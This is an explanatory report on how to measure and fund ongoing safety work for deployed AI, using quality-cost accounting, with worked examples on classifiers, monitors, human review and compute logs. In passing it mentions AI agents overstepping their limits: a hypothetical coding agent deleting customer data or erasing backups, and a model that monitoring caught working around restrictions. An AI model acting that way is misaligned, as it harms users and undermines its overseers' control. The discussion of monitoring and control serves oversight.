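# Measuring and paying for ongoing safety work on deployed AI systems

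## Quality costs and the safety work that continues after release

Safety work on an AI system is any activity meant to make the system less likely to cause harm, or to find and limit the harm it causes. Developers do some of this work before releasing a model. The rest continues for as long as the model is in use, and takes staff time, computing power and money every month. Manufacturers have long had similar expenses for keeping defects out of their products, and in the mid-twentieth century they developed quality-cost accounting to add them up. This method compares what a company spends on avoiding and finding defects with what the defects cost.

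### Why the work recurs

Checking software does not stop at release. Zrymiak (2020), in *Cost of Quality*, applied the factory method to information technology and treated checking as part of maintenance for the whole life of the product. For an AI model in use, the recurring tasks are these:

- **Safety training.** Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to keep within its instructions. They train it again when users find a way round.
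- **Testing.** This includes red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker.
- **Monitoring.** A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that screens a system's inputs, outputs or actions for signs of harm while people are using it.
- **Human review.** Reviewers look at what the monitor has flagged and separate real failures from false alarms, meaning harmless activity that the monitor flagged or blocked.
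- **Incident response.** When something gets through, staff have to stop it, trace the cause, tell the people affected and repair what they can.
- **Outside evaluation.** An evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer, tests the system or audits the developer's own checks.
- **Upkeep of the checks.** Test questions leak or become too easy, and a monitor tuned to last year's misuse misses this year's.

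The most obvious reason safety costs continue after release is that use keeps growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the third-quarter revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $16.8 billion, up 45% from three months earlier, and called the quarter disappointing. Revenue is a rougher guide to how much checking there is to do than the number of tokens, the short fragments of text in which developers measure and price the use of a model. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that in July, token volume at Vercel, a software company that uses Claude and resells access to it, rose 59% and spending rose 37%, while the average price of a token fell 13.6%. A monitor that reads every token would have had 59% more to read, funded by 37% more revenue. Unless the monitor also became cheaper to run, its cost rose as a share of revenue.

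New models also replace old ones quickly. Mowshowitz, explaining Anthropic's slower quarter, mentioned customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, three versions of one model line. Each version needs its own tests. Training that improves a model in one respect can undo its good behaviour in another, so a pass for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Misuse also changes because, unlike manufacturing defects, it involves people who adapt to the checks. A fraudster whose request the model refuses will reword it and try again, and may then share the wording that worked.

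### How manufacturers came to count quality costs

The engineer Joseph Juran gave quality costs their first well-known treatment in his 1951 *Quality Control Handbook*. According to a history of the quality movement published by Simon & Schuster, he called avoidable quality costs "gold in the mine" because the money was already inside the company and managers only had to find it. Austenfeld's primer *The Cost of Quality* traces the classification of these costs to a 1945 proposal that divided them into prevention, appraisal and failure.

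The American Society for Quality credits Armand Feigenbaum, who ran quality control at General Electric, with the first text to divide quality costs into prevention, appraisal, internal failure and external failure. He brought the scheme to general managers in "Total Quality Control", a 1956 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. A US Defense Department specification, in force from 1963 to 1996, required many contractors to collect quality-cost data and use it in running their quality programmes. *A Guide to Quality Cost Analysis*, by two Stanford engineers, Morgan and Ireson (1967), showed companies how to build the accounts they needed to comply.

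Philip Crosby, whose *Quality Is Free* appeared in 1979, thought most companies used the cost-of-quality method badly. In Quality Digest's *The Cost of Quality and Price of Nonconformance*, he recalled a seminar in the late 1950s on a General Electric case that compared two assembly lines in money terms. He found it a revelation, but managers elsewhere seemed to treat the cost of quality as a tax, working out what level was normal for their kind of business and then doing nothing. As quality director of the conglomerate ITT from 1965, Crosby instead counted the cost of every activity that would have been unnecessary had people done the work as agreed. The usual calculations had produced a figure of 3% or 4% of revenue. Crosby's figure was about 25%, and ITT brought it below 6% over the next few years.

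There is reason for some caution about the fall to 6%, because Crosby later sold this approach as a consultant and nobody knows what would have happened at ITT without it. The gap between 4% and 25% within one company is more instructive, because much of it came from a decision about what to count.

The title of Crosby's 1979 book, *Quality Is Free*, has misled people. Crosby conceded in *What's Free and What Costs?* that quality control costs money, but said that doing the work as planned is free, and that a company that does so no longer needs all the inspectors. That hope carries over poorly to AI because, while a factory can specify what a part must do, nobody can list everything a general-purpose model must never do, and the people who probe it for weaknesses keep adding to the list. An AI developer should therefore expect to keep paying for checks however good its training becomes.

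Quality-cost accounting has spread beyond factories. *Applying Cost of Quality to a Service Business* describes how Xerox used it in a division that sold services. But Schiffauerova and Thomson (2006) found in their literature survey, *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices*, that most quality programmes do not use it. The companies that did had cut their quality costs, most often with the classical model of prevention, appraisal and failure. This is encouraging, though companies whose attempts failed had less reason to publish.

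### The four categories

This section uses two invented companies as examples. One makes brake hoses. The other developed a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on customers' computers, and the failure it fears most is the agent deleting a customer's data.

**Prevention cost** is money, compute or staff time spent to keep failures from happening. The hose maker teaches its workers to set the machine that crimps the metal fittings. The AI developer trains its model on thousands of cases in which the right move is to ask before deleting anything.

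**Appraisal cost** is the cost of checking whether a product or system behaves as required, by testing, monitoring, review or audit. At the factory, an inspector tests hoses from each batch at well above normal brake pressure. The developer runs a monitor that checks each command before the agent carries it out, and pays reviewers to look at the commands the monitor holds back.

**Internal failure cost** is the cost of a failure caught before it harms anyone outside the organization. For example, a factory scraps a batch that fails a pressure test, or a developer postpones a release and retrains the model because a pre-release test showed it erasing backups to free up disk space. IISE's *Measuring the cost of quality* gives a test for this category, which is whether the cost would disappear if there were no defects. By that test, reinspecting a repaired product is also a failure cost, even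 though it looks the same as appraisal.

**External failure cost** is the cost of a failure that reaches users or third parties, whoever bears it. When hoses burst on the road, the manufacturer faces a recall and lawsuits, and drivers risk injury. If the agent wipes a shop's order records, the developer refunds the subscription, the shop loses a week's sales, and its customers wait for orders the shop no longer has on record.

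Factories separate internal from external failures at delivery, which works because a product leaves the factory only once. An AI service usually keeps running on computers that the developer or a hosting company controls, so a monitor can still stop a bad command months after release. For AI, it is therefore more sensible to count a failure as external once it harms someone outside. If the monitor blocks a harmful deletion, the time an engineer spends working out what went wrong is an internal failure cost, even though the model was released long ago.

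Morgan and Ireson disliked two of these names. They thought "prevention" was too narrow for everything that goes into making a good product, and that "appraisal" suggested only judging existing goods, not using the results to improve the next ones. The standard names have stuck, but the second complaint is relevant to AI, where a good part of the value of a failed test comes from how the developer uses it in the next round of training.

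### One total, and why ordinary accounts hide it

The central claim of the method is that the four costs belong in one sum:

total quality cost = prevention + appraisal + internal failure + external failure

A company directly chooses how much to spend on prevention and appraisal. The costs of internal and external failure depend partly on those choices and partly on luck. Morgan and Ireson therefore called the first pair controllable and the second pair resultant, and held that a quality-cost system can save money only by reducing resultant costs. So spending on prevention and appraisal should be judged by its effect on failures. Specialists disagree about whether the total is lowest at zero defects or somewhere short of it, but they add up the same four costs.

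Suppose that the coding agent's quality costs for one year total $20 million: $4 million for prevention, $3 million for appraisal, $3 million for internal failure and $10 million for external failure. The developer adds a second monitor for $1 million. The monitor catches more bad commands, so handling them adds $0.5 million to internal failure costs, but external failure costs fall by $4 million. The total falls to $17.5 million. A finance director who looked only at appraisal would see spending rise by a third and miss the overall saving.

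Ordinary accounts encourage that view because they sort spending by what the company bought or which department bought it, and leave out why. At the hose factory, the cost of scrap is recorded under materials. Austenfeld points out that some companies even build an expected rate of scrap into a product's standard cost, so the loss no longer shows up as a loss. An AI developer's emergency retraining run would probably be recorded under research computing. If an engineer prepares safety-training data on Monday, runs tests on Tuesday and spends the rest of the week on an incident, one salary covers work in three categories. CQE Academy's *Cost Of Quality History & Introduction* describes the same difficulty with factory engineers, and uses the trade's name for all the effort spent redoing work, the "hidden factory".

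Some costs never appear in a company's accounts. A customer who leaves quietly after a bad experience generates no invoice, and harm to strangers costs the company nothing unless they sue or it chooses to compensate them. Morgan and Ireson reported that a company's first estimate of its failure costs was almost always too low. According to Quality Digest, when IBM added up its quality costs, its chairman John Akers was "surprised and disturbed" to find that about a quarter went to prevention and appraisal and three quarters to failure.

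The new accounts also have weaknesses. The saving from a quality programme is the difference between the actual total and what the total would have been without the programme, which can only be estimated. Effects can also arrive late, so a cut in training looks like pure saving at first. Morgan and Ireson noted that when companies cut back employee training after scrap had fallen, scrap frequently rose again as the training "wears off".

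### Who can pay

The developer is the obvious party to pay for safety work, since it controls the model and runs most of the checks. Customers can also pay, by employing their own reviewers or accepting a higher price for a better-checked service. In some fields a third party pays, as when a health insurer or government programme reimburses a hospital for scans that an AI system has helped to read. Liability insurers can fund checks or require them as a condition of cover, because they would have to pay for failures. The public contributes through taxes when a government agency tests models, and involuntarily when it suffers harm from failures.

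Most buyers currently pay for output. Anthropic charges by the token, and its invoices don't distinguish tokens that a monitor has screened from unchecked ones. Buyers have also begun to watch the price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as entering a phase of "sticker shock", and cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after firms invested in AI.

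The second monitor lowered the total by $2.5 million. But if $3 million of the $4 million in avoided harm would have fallen on customers and strangers, the developer has spent $1.5 million to save itself $1 million. The monitor has raised the developer's private cost (the part of the loss that falls on the company) while lowering the social cost (the whole loss to everyone). Unless somebody pays for the checking itself, the developer has a financial reason to leave the monitor out. Some losses would be too large for any company to compensate for. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in a filing made before it offered shares to the public, told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

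Anyone who draws up, funds or judges a safety budget therefore needs to know what the work costs across all four categories. They also need to know whether developers and their customers underinvest, that is, spend less on checking than would minimise the total social cost of checks and failures. If they do, the remaining question is which arrangements sustain funding after the first year, when nothing has gone wrong and the monitor looks like only an expense.

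## Sorting safety work into cost accounts

Anyone drawing up a safety budget has to list its accounts before filling in the numbers. This means deciding which activities go under each of the four categories, what unit to count them in, and which company records to take the counts from. Software companies faced this problem before AI developers did, and much of what they worked out also applies to AI safety work.

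### What changes when the product is software

Kılınç (2026) points out in *Cost of Quality Analysis for an Embedded Communication Project* that most of the quality cost of software is people's time, which teams rarely track separately from the rest of development. Kılınç studied one industrial project, a real-time communication system that combined software with reprogrammable chips. Kılınç classed planning, clarifying requirements, design reviews and training as prevention, and inspections, tests and simulations as appraisal. Debugging and redesign before delivery counted as internal failures, while failed demonstrations and defects that outside teams found counted as external failures.

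Kılınç kept separate accounts for software, hardware and system management, because a fault that shows up in one layer often starts in another. AI products have the same problem. When a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the cause may be the model or the product team's decision to give the agent permission to delete. Kılınç also added an account for "value-added" activities, which keeps ordinary engineering out of the quality total.

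The project had no detailed record of hours, so Kılınç estimated them from project documents, expert judgement and, as an experiment, a language model. By these estimates, much of the software effort was rework from fitting the parts together, while most of the hardware effort went into early prevention. Kılınç offers the method as an aid to decisions, not as precise accounting, and rough estimates from one project cannot give an AI developer a benchmark. But the project suggests that a developer can start sorting its safety work into cost accounts before it has detailed timesheets.

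### The table of accounts

For an AI system in use, the accounts could look like this:

| Category | Activity | Unit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Safety training, including preparing the examples | GPU-hours, staff hours | Job logs, timesheets |
| Prevention | Safety research for later versions | GPU-hours, staff hours | Job logs, project lists |
| Prevention | Limits on what the system can reach or change | Staff hours | Design documents, code changes |
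| Appraisal | Tests and red-teaming, before and after release | GPU-hours, staff hours | Test logs |
| Appraisal | Monitors on live use | GPU-hours | Job logs |
| Appraisal | Human review of flagged activity | Staff hours, contractors' fees | Review queue, invoices |
| Appraisal | Outside evaluators and rewards for finding weaknesses | Fees | Contracts, invoices |
| Appraisal | False alarms | Lost sales, support hours | Appeals, cancellations |
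| Internal failure | Investigating a harmful action that a check stopped | Staff hours | Incident tickets |
| Internal failure | Retraining and retesting after a failed test | GPU-hours, staff hours | Job logs, test logs |
| Internal failure | Postponed release | Lost sales | Release calendar, sales forecast |
| External failure | Incident response, refunds and legal work | Staff hours, money | Incident tickets, ledger |
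| External failure | Harm to users and third parties | Money, mostly estimated | Claims, complaints, surveys |

The accounts should record GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the specialised chips that train and run AI models) and staff hours alongside spending, because prices change. If the price of a GPU-hour halves, spending on a monitor can fall even though the monitor checks more traffic than before. The accounts should record lost sales as the profit the company missed rather than the full price. If a customer cancels a $100 subscription that would have cost $60 to serve, the loss is $40.

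Safety work can also move from one unit of cost to another. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past its classifiers, the models that screen for forbidden content. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all the bounty's participants together. In October the company announced that it had met the goal with an automated red-teaming system. Bounties are recorded as fees, while automated attacks use GPU-hours, so a company that replaced one with the other and tracked only its invoices would conclude that appraisal had become cheaper, even if the total cost had not fallen.

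### A rule for work with two purposes

Much safety work also helps the product, and some of it fits two categories. A workable rule is to decide the category and the amount separately.

Safety work that changes the system is a prevention cost, work that finds out how the system behaves is an appraisal cost, and a cost that only failures create is a failure cost. The company estimates what it would have spent on the same work if it had cared only about the product, and records the difference between that and its actual spending as a safety cost.

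The running cost of a classifier that detects and blocks harmful commands is an appraisal cost. Blocking a command prevents harm, but the model has already produced the bad command by the time the classifier stops it, just as a factory inspector pulls a hose off the line after it has been made badly. Investigating the blocked command is an internal failure cost. If the classifier blocks a harmless command and the customer leaves, the lost sale goes under appraisal, because it could have happened with a model that never misbehaved.

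Risk assessors may want a different grouping. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after the fact from blocking measures, and groups blocking classifiers with sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can touch. That grouping makes sense for assessing what would stop an attack. The cost accounts list the two separately because a sandbox detects nothing and so belongs under prevention.

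**Safety training that also improves the product.** Suppose a training run teaches the coding agent to ask before deleting, and the same examples make it better at following instructions. The run is prevention work, but only the cost that the safety examples added to the run counts as safety spending.

When safety research also advances capability, the company has to guess what it would have funded anyway, because nobody knows in advance what a research project will yield. The least bad practice is to fix the split between the safety and product budgets when managers approve the project, and not change it later. Otherwise managers will move any safety research that turns out to be commercially useful into the product budget, and the safety account will contain only the projects with no other use.

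How safety work is classified can affect policy as well as bookkeeping. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed-share rules Gan tested, committing to a share before knowing how well safety research would work had little downside, except where the safety work also advanced capability.

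**Tests the company needs for sales anyway.** If corporate customers refuse to buy without a security test, the test adds nothing to the cost of safety. The company should still list it at zero, with its full cost beside it. Otherwise nobody responsible for safety will notice when customers stop asking for the test and the sales department drops it.

### How much the total moves

The developer of the coding agent in the earlier example spent $4 million on prevention and $3 million on appraisal. Both are marginal figures, following the rule above. The table, again with invented numbers, shows the same year's work under three treatments of joint costs, in millions of dollars.

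| Work | Full cost | By share | At the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with no purpose except safety | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Training run with safety and product examples | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Research on why the agent forgets instructions | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Tests that customers also require | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Prevention and appraisal** | **17.0** | **9.5** | **7.0** |

The training run cost $6 million. A third of its examples concern safety, so safety's proportional share of the cost is $2 million. The run would have cost $5 million without those examples, so their marginal cost is $1 million. The product team would have paid for $3.5 million of the research on its own. The safety team added $0.5 million of deletion tests to the ones customers wanted.

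Failure costs were $13 million, so the total quality cost for the year is $30 million, $22.5 million or $20 million for the same work.

The marginal figure is the right one for deciding whether to add or cut something, because it is the amount of money the decision would change. Its weakness is that it depends on an assumption about what the company would otherwise have done, and the company makes that assumption itself. Two departments can each claim that the other would have paid, in which case the cost appears in neither account.

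Shares are more useful for dividing a bill between departments or payers, but they depend on the unit counted. If the safety examples are short, they might be a third of the examples but only a tenth of the tokens, so the safety share of the training run would be $2 million counted by examples and $0.6 million counted by tokens. Full costing is the easiest method to check, and it makes a company look the most careful. It also counts the same money twice if the product department reports the full cost of the run too. A budget should state its marginal total, with the full cost in the next column, so readers can see how much depends on the company's judgement.

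### Anthropic's 6%

The best public measurement so far covers only computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

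According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company chose compute because it considered it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and it set out its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements. Chip use leaves records that an auditor can inspect, which makes it easier to verify than how researchers spend their time.

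The meaning of the 6% depends on how a lab labels work that serves both safety and capability. If it labels a job as safety only when the job has no capability benefit, its share is a minimum, but if any safety purpose is enough, the share is closer to a maximum. Two labs that both report 6% could therefore be doing very different amounts of safety work, and a comparison has to start with their labelling rules. For the same week, Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of research compute. Adding the two percentages could count some jobs twice, because an AI agent can run a safety experiment.

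The larger limitation is that the estimate is a share of research compute, so it leaves out monitors that screen customers' requests while the company is serving them. For a widely used system, these monitors may be the largest appraisal cost, and a company could double this monitoring without changing the 6% figure. Some other monitors may well run on research compute, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists monitoring during training and testing alongside monitoring of staff's everyday use of the models.

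The figure also leaves out non-computing costs, such as human reviewers, outside evaluators, bounty payments and lawyers, and it has no line for failures. It covers only eight days, so the start or end of one large training run could shift the percentages noticeably.

The 6% is not directly comparable with figures from older industries. Kılınç cites industrial cases in which appraisal alone reached 21% of development costs for real-time embedded software, but that figure is a share of money, covers only one category, and comes from products where testing has to include the hardware. It doesn't show that Anthropic should spend three times as much.

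### One pool of chips

Even a small percentage of Anthropic's spending is a large sum. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so one percent is about $100 million. If we assume, purely for illustration, that half of the spending went to research, a 6% safety share of that half would have been about $300 million for the quarter.

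Even if a company's accounts separated compute for serving paying customers from all other compute, an outsider could not use them to replace the assumption with a figure, because both categories would mix safety with other work. The first would include monitoring of paying customers' traffic, and the second would include safety training along with research that makes models more capable.

Reports on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October, give a sense of how much compute it plans to buy. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its headline figure from the filing, and Mowshowitz put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, but neither number helps with a safety budget.

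Running all work on one pool of chips makes engineering sense, because chips reserved for safety would sit idle for part of the day. The same chips can process customer requests at noon and run red-team tests at night. But because the chips are shared, no one can find the cost of safety by looking up which ones belong to the safety team, so somebody has to record what each job was for.

### Logging every job

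*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes such a record in some detail. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from capability research, and outsiders could check this only if they knew where a company's compute goes. A week earlier, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) made the general case for audited reports, with an example that split compute into AI research, safety research and serving customers. Dean and Larsen's scheme has a separate label for monitoring, which makes it much more useful for measuring quality costs.

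Under their proposal, a company logs every job with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

- **Research:** the owner, the code and datasets, and links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs it started in turn.
- **Serving customers:** the customer's key or login, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the material later feeds into training.
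- **Internal use of models:** much the same, with a link to any research jobs that the use launched.
- **Monitoring:** the owner, the model, the number of tokens, and a link to the job under watch.

The log also keeps transcripts, except where the company has promised not to retain the text. The most valuable field for cost accounting is the link from a monitor to the job it watches. It would let the developer charge each monitor to a product and work out the monitor's cost per request.

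The company then converts its different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it improves capability at all, even when it also benefits safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also much rather classify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, because companies under a limit will reframe their projects to avoid it.

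That rule works well for enforcing a slowdown but poorly for a safety budget, because it would entirely exclude the coding-agent developer's training run and research from the safety total. Only $6 million of the $17 million in the table's full-cost column would remain. A developer can use the same log for both purposes if it adds a field for the marginal safety cost of each mixed job.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented disclosure. Capability research takes 64% of all compute, other research 4%, monitors against misuse 4%, and serving customers 19%. Another 2% is customer use that feeds back into training, and 7% of the compute sits idle. The 4% for other research is about 6% of all research compute, the same as Anthropic's estimate for July. Other research and monitors together take 8% of total compute, so in this example a reader who saw only the research share would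 miss half of that work.

A company could game the system by describing capability research as safety research, or by running it on rented chips that the log doesn't cover. It could also serve customers and then train on the results, which is why the log includes a question about training. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic scheme is not robust enough against a company with strong reasons to cheat. Their remedies include an outside auditor and published descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly drawn projects outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. They also want the disclosure to go through a channel where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving later to financial filings.

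Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that, with further measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail". If the 6% means six points of total compute, an auditor could still tell whether capability research had fallen from 64% to 20%, but the error would be larger than the entire 4% allotted to monitors in the example.

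The incentive to label work one way or another depends on how the figures will be used. A company that must meet a minimum safety share will want to call more of its work safety, while a department head defending a project from cuts may prefer to call it product development. An auditor of a safety budget should therefore sample both work labeled as safety and work labeled as something else. Dean and Larsen's random sample comes only from work that a company says is not capability research, so it would catch inflated safety claims but miss safety work filed under the product.

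## Measuring what prevention and checking cost

The cost of checking live use is the easiest safety cost to measure, because most checks increase with the number of requests and are counted in the logs. The costs of delay, repeated testing and lost capability are harder to estimate. Customers also bear some of the cost, and their spending doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

### The cost of checking one request

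Large developers often check live traffic in stages. A cheap classifier reads every request and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive one, and people look at the few cases that are still doubtful. The average cost is then:

appraisal cost per request = sum over stages of (share of requests reaching the stage × cost of the stage) + (share sent to people × cost of a review)

A hypothetical assistant answers 10 million requests a day. Each costs $0.01 to serve, for a total of $100,000 a day. The assistant's first classifier costs 1% as much as serving a request, and its second costs 30% as much.

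| Check | Requests a day | Cost of each check | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, on every request | 10,000,000 | $0.0001 | $1,000 |
| Second classifier, on 5% | 500,000 | $0.003 | $1,500 |
| Human review, on 0.02% | 2,000 | $4 | $8,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$10,500** |

Checking adds 10.5% to the cost of serving. Human reviewers see one request in 5,000 but account for about three quarters of that added cost. At $48 an hour, a five-minute review costs the company $4. The 2,000 daily reviews take 167 hours, so the company needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day, before allowing for breaks or second opinions. If a tenth of the cases went to a biologist at $40 each, review would cost $15,200 a day instead of $8,000.

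If 1,900 of the 2,000 cases are false alarms, halving them leaves 1,050 reviews at a cost of $4,200. The daily bill drops by $3,800 to $6,700, or 6.7% of serving cost. Running both classifiers for free would save only $2,500. If a better second classifier halved the false alarms, the developer could therefore pay about three and a half times as much for it and still break even. The improvement has to come from telling harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Making the classifier less sensitive also reduces false alarms, but it lets more real failures through, and their cost is then counted in the failure accounts.

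The formula covers only running costs. A team also has to build the classifiers and keep them current, and at $2 million a year, that team would add about $5,500 a day to this assistant's costs.

### What safety classifiers have cost in practice

Anthropic has published how much extra compute successive versions of its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons use. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could easily have been 0.2 or 0.6 points.

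According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the successor adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the designs that led to it:

| Design | Compute (older system = 100) | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
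| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper classifier first, stronger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The formula accounts for most of the last saving. In the third design, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average request took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second classifier. The final design replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to 0.055. This is about an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues reported.

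The final design used much less compute, but its improvement in refusals is less clear. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% from 2025, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the newer comparison. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model, so a budget for a small model would need to allow a larger share for the same second-stage classifier. The 1% also excludes human review, which was the largest item for the invented assistant.

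### False alarms and delay

Anthropic's later classifiers apply to a much wider range of requests and interrupt users more often. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to approved users. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that the older model stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so this figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.05%.

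An average also hides differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a broader test of agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 22.0% overall. False alarms could therefore affect a biologist much more than an office manager using the same product.

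A developer can estimate that price by multiplying the number of customers interrupted by false alarms, the increase in each one's chance of leaving, and the profit lost when one leaves. If each of the assistant's 1,900 daily false alarms interrupts a customer, and one in a hundred of those customers cancels because of it, ending a subscription that earned $40 in profit, the loss is $760 a day. The cancellation rate is the hardest of these to estimate, but the developer can do it by comparing interrupted customers with similar ones who weren't interrupted. The number of interruptions is easier to estimate, even before launch. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, ran their final system on real traffic for a month in "shadow" mode, which doesn't affect users.

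Customers can count interruptions only if they can see them. Some of Fable 5's safeguards were at first invisible to users. Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives, but admitted that this was "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It made these safeguards visible and said that flagged requests from customers' software would return a reason. A business can log those reasons and work out what the checks cost it.

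Developers can also accept more false alarms to avoid delaying a launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Improving the classifier later took several weeks, as staff rewrote its rules, asked experts to comment, prepared new training data, and then retrained and tested it. Biology-related handovers to the weaker model fell by about 85% in testing. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that, according to Anthropic, the next version's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Neither percentage can be converted into money without knowing how many false alarms there were at the start.

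A delayed release costs the company the profit it loses for good, so sales that only arrive later count for much less. Waiting for scheduled tests is an appraisal cost and waiting after a failed test is an internal failure cost, but some delays involve both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a 2026 case in which the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. The lost time is an internal failure cost because failures prompted the pause, while running the new classifier is an appraisal cost.

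Checks also add a smaller delay to each request. A check that runs on the complete answer before releasing it makes every user wait, while one that runs as the model writes adds very little delay. The log should record the slowest 1% of requests separately from the average, because a few very slow answers can annoy people more than a slight slowdown in all of them.

### Monitoring a developer's own agents

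Developers also have to monitor the AI agents they use internally to write code and run experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic listed offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, and monitoring of proposed code changes among its internal checks. Offline monitors read the record of an agent's actions afterwards, so they don't slow anyone down and can run when chips would otherwise be idle, but they cannot stop an action. By the summer, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

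Anthropic discloses more about what its monitoring covers than about what it costs. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed the August risk report, says Anthropic runs two offline monitors on internal traffic and samples different kinds of traffic at different rates. A model called Opus 4.6 fully checks one kind, agents' responses that include extended reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It doesn't report how many responses people had to read to establish that, so outsiders can't fill in the most expensive part of the formula.

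List prices give a rough idea of the rest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. At those rates, a monitor of the same size that reads everything an agent writes and returns a one-word verdict costs a fifth as much as the writing. Reading a random tenth of the responses costs a fiftieth as much as the writing. Anthropic itself presumably pays less than these customer prices, but a monitor that also needs the agent's instructions and files for context must read far more.

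Monitoring costs can be low because the monitor is efficient or because it isn't running. Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts that traffic at about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The monitoring cost per exchange would have looked low in those months because these exchanges weren't being checked. The accounts therefore need to show, beside each cost, the share of all traffic, from every source, that was checked.

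### Paying for the same tests again

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in early November. A developer releasing models at that rate repeats its main tests about five times a year, in addition to testing unfinished versions.

Few prices for large safety evaluations have been published, and the nearest substitute is the price of coding tests. Anthropic reports that on CursorBench, a set of coding tasks run by the software company Cursor, Fable 5.1 cost $3.53 a task at a medium setting and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5.69 at its highest. One attempt at each task is rarely enough, because a model may succeed at a task on one try and fail on another. Anthropic ran 66 tasks 15 times each for another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. At $3.53 a try, those 990 tries would cost about $3,500, although long tasks at the highest setting would probably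 cost several times that.

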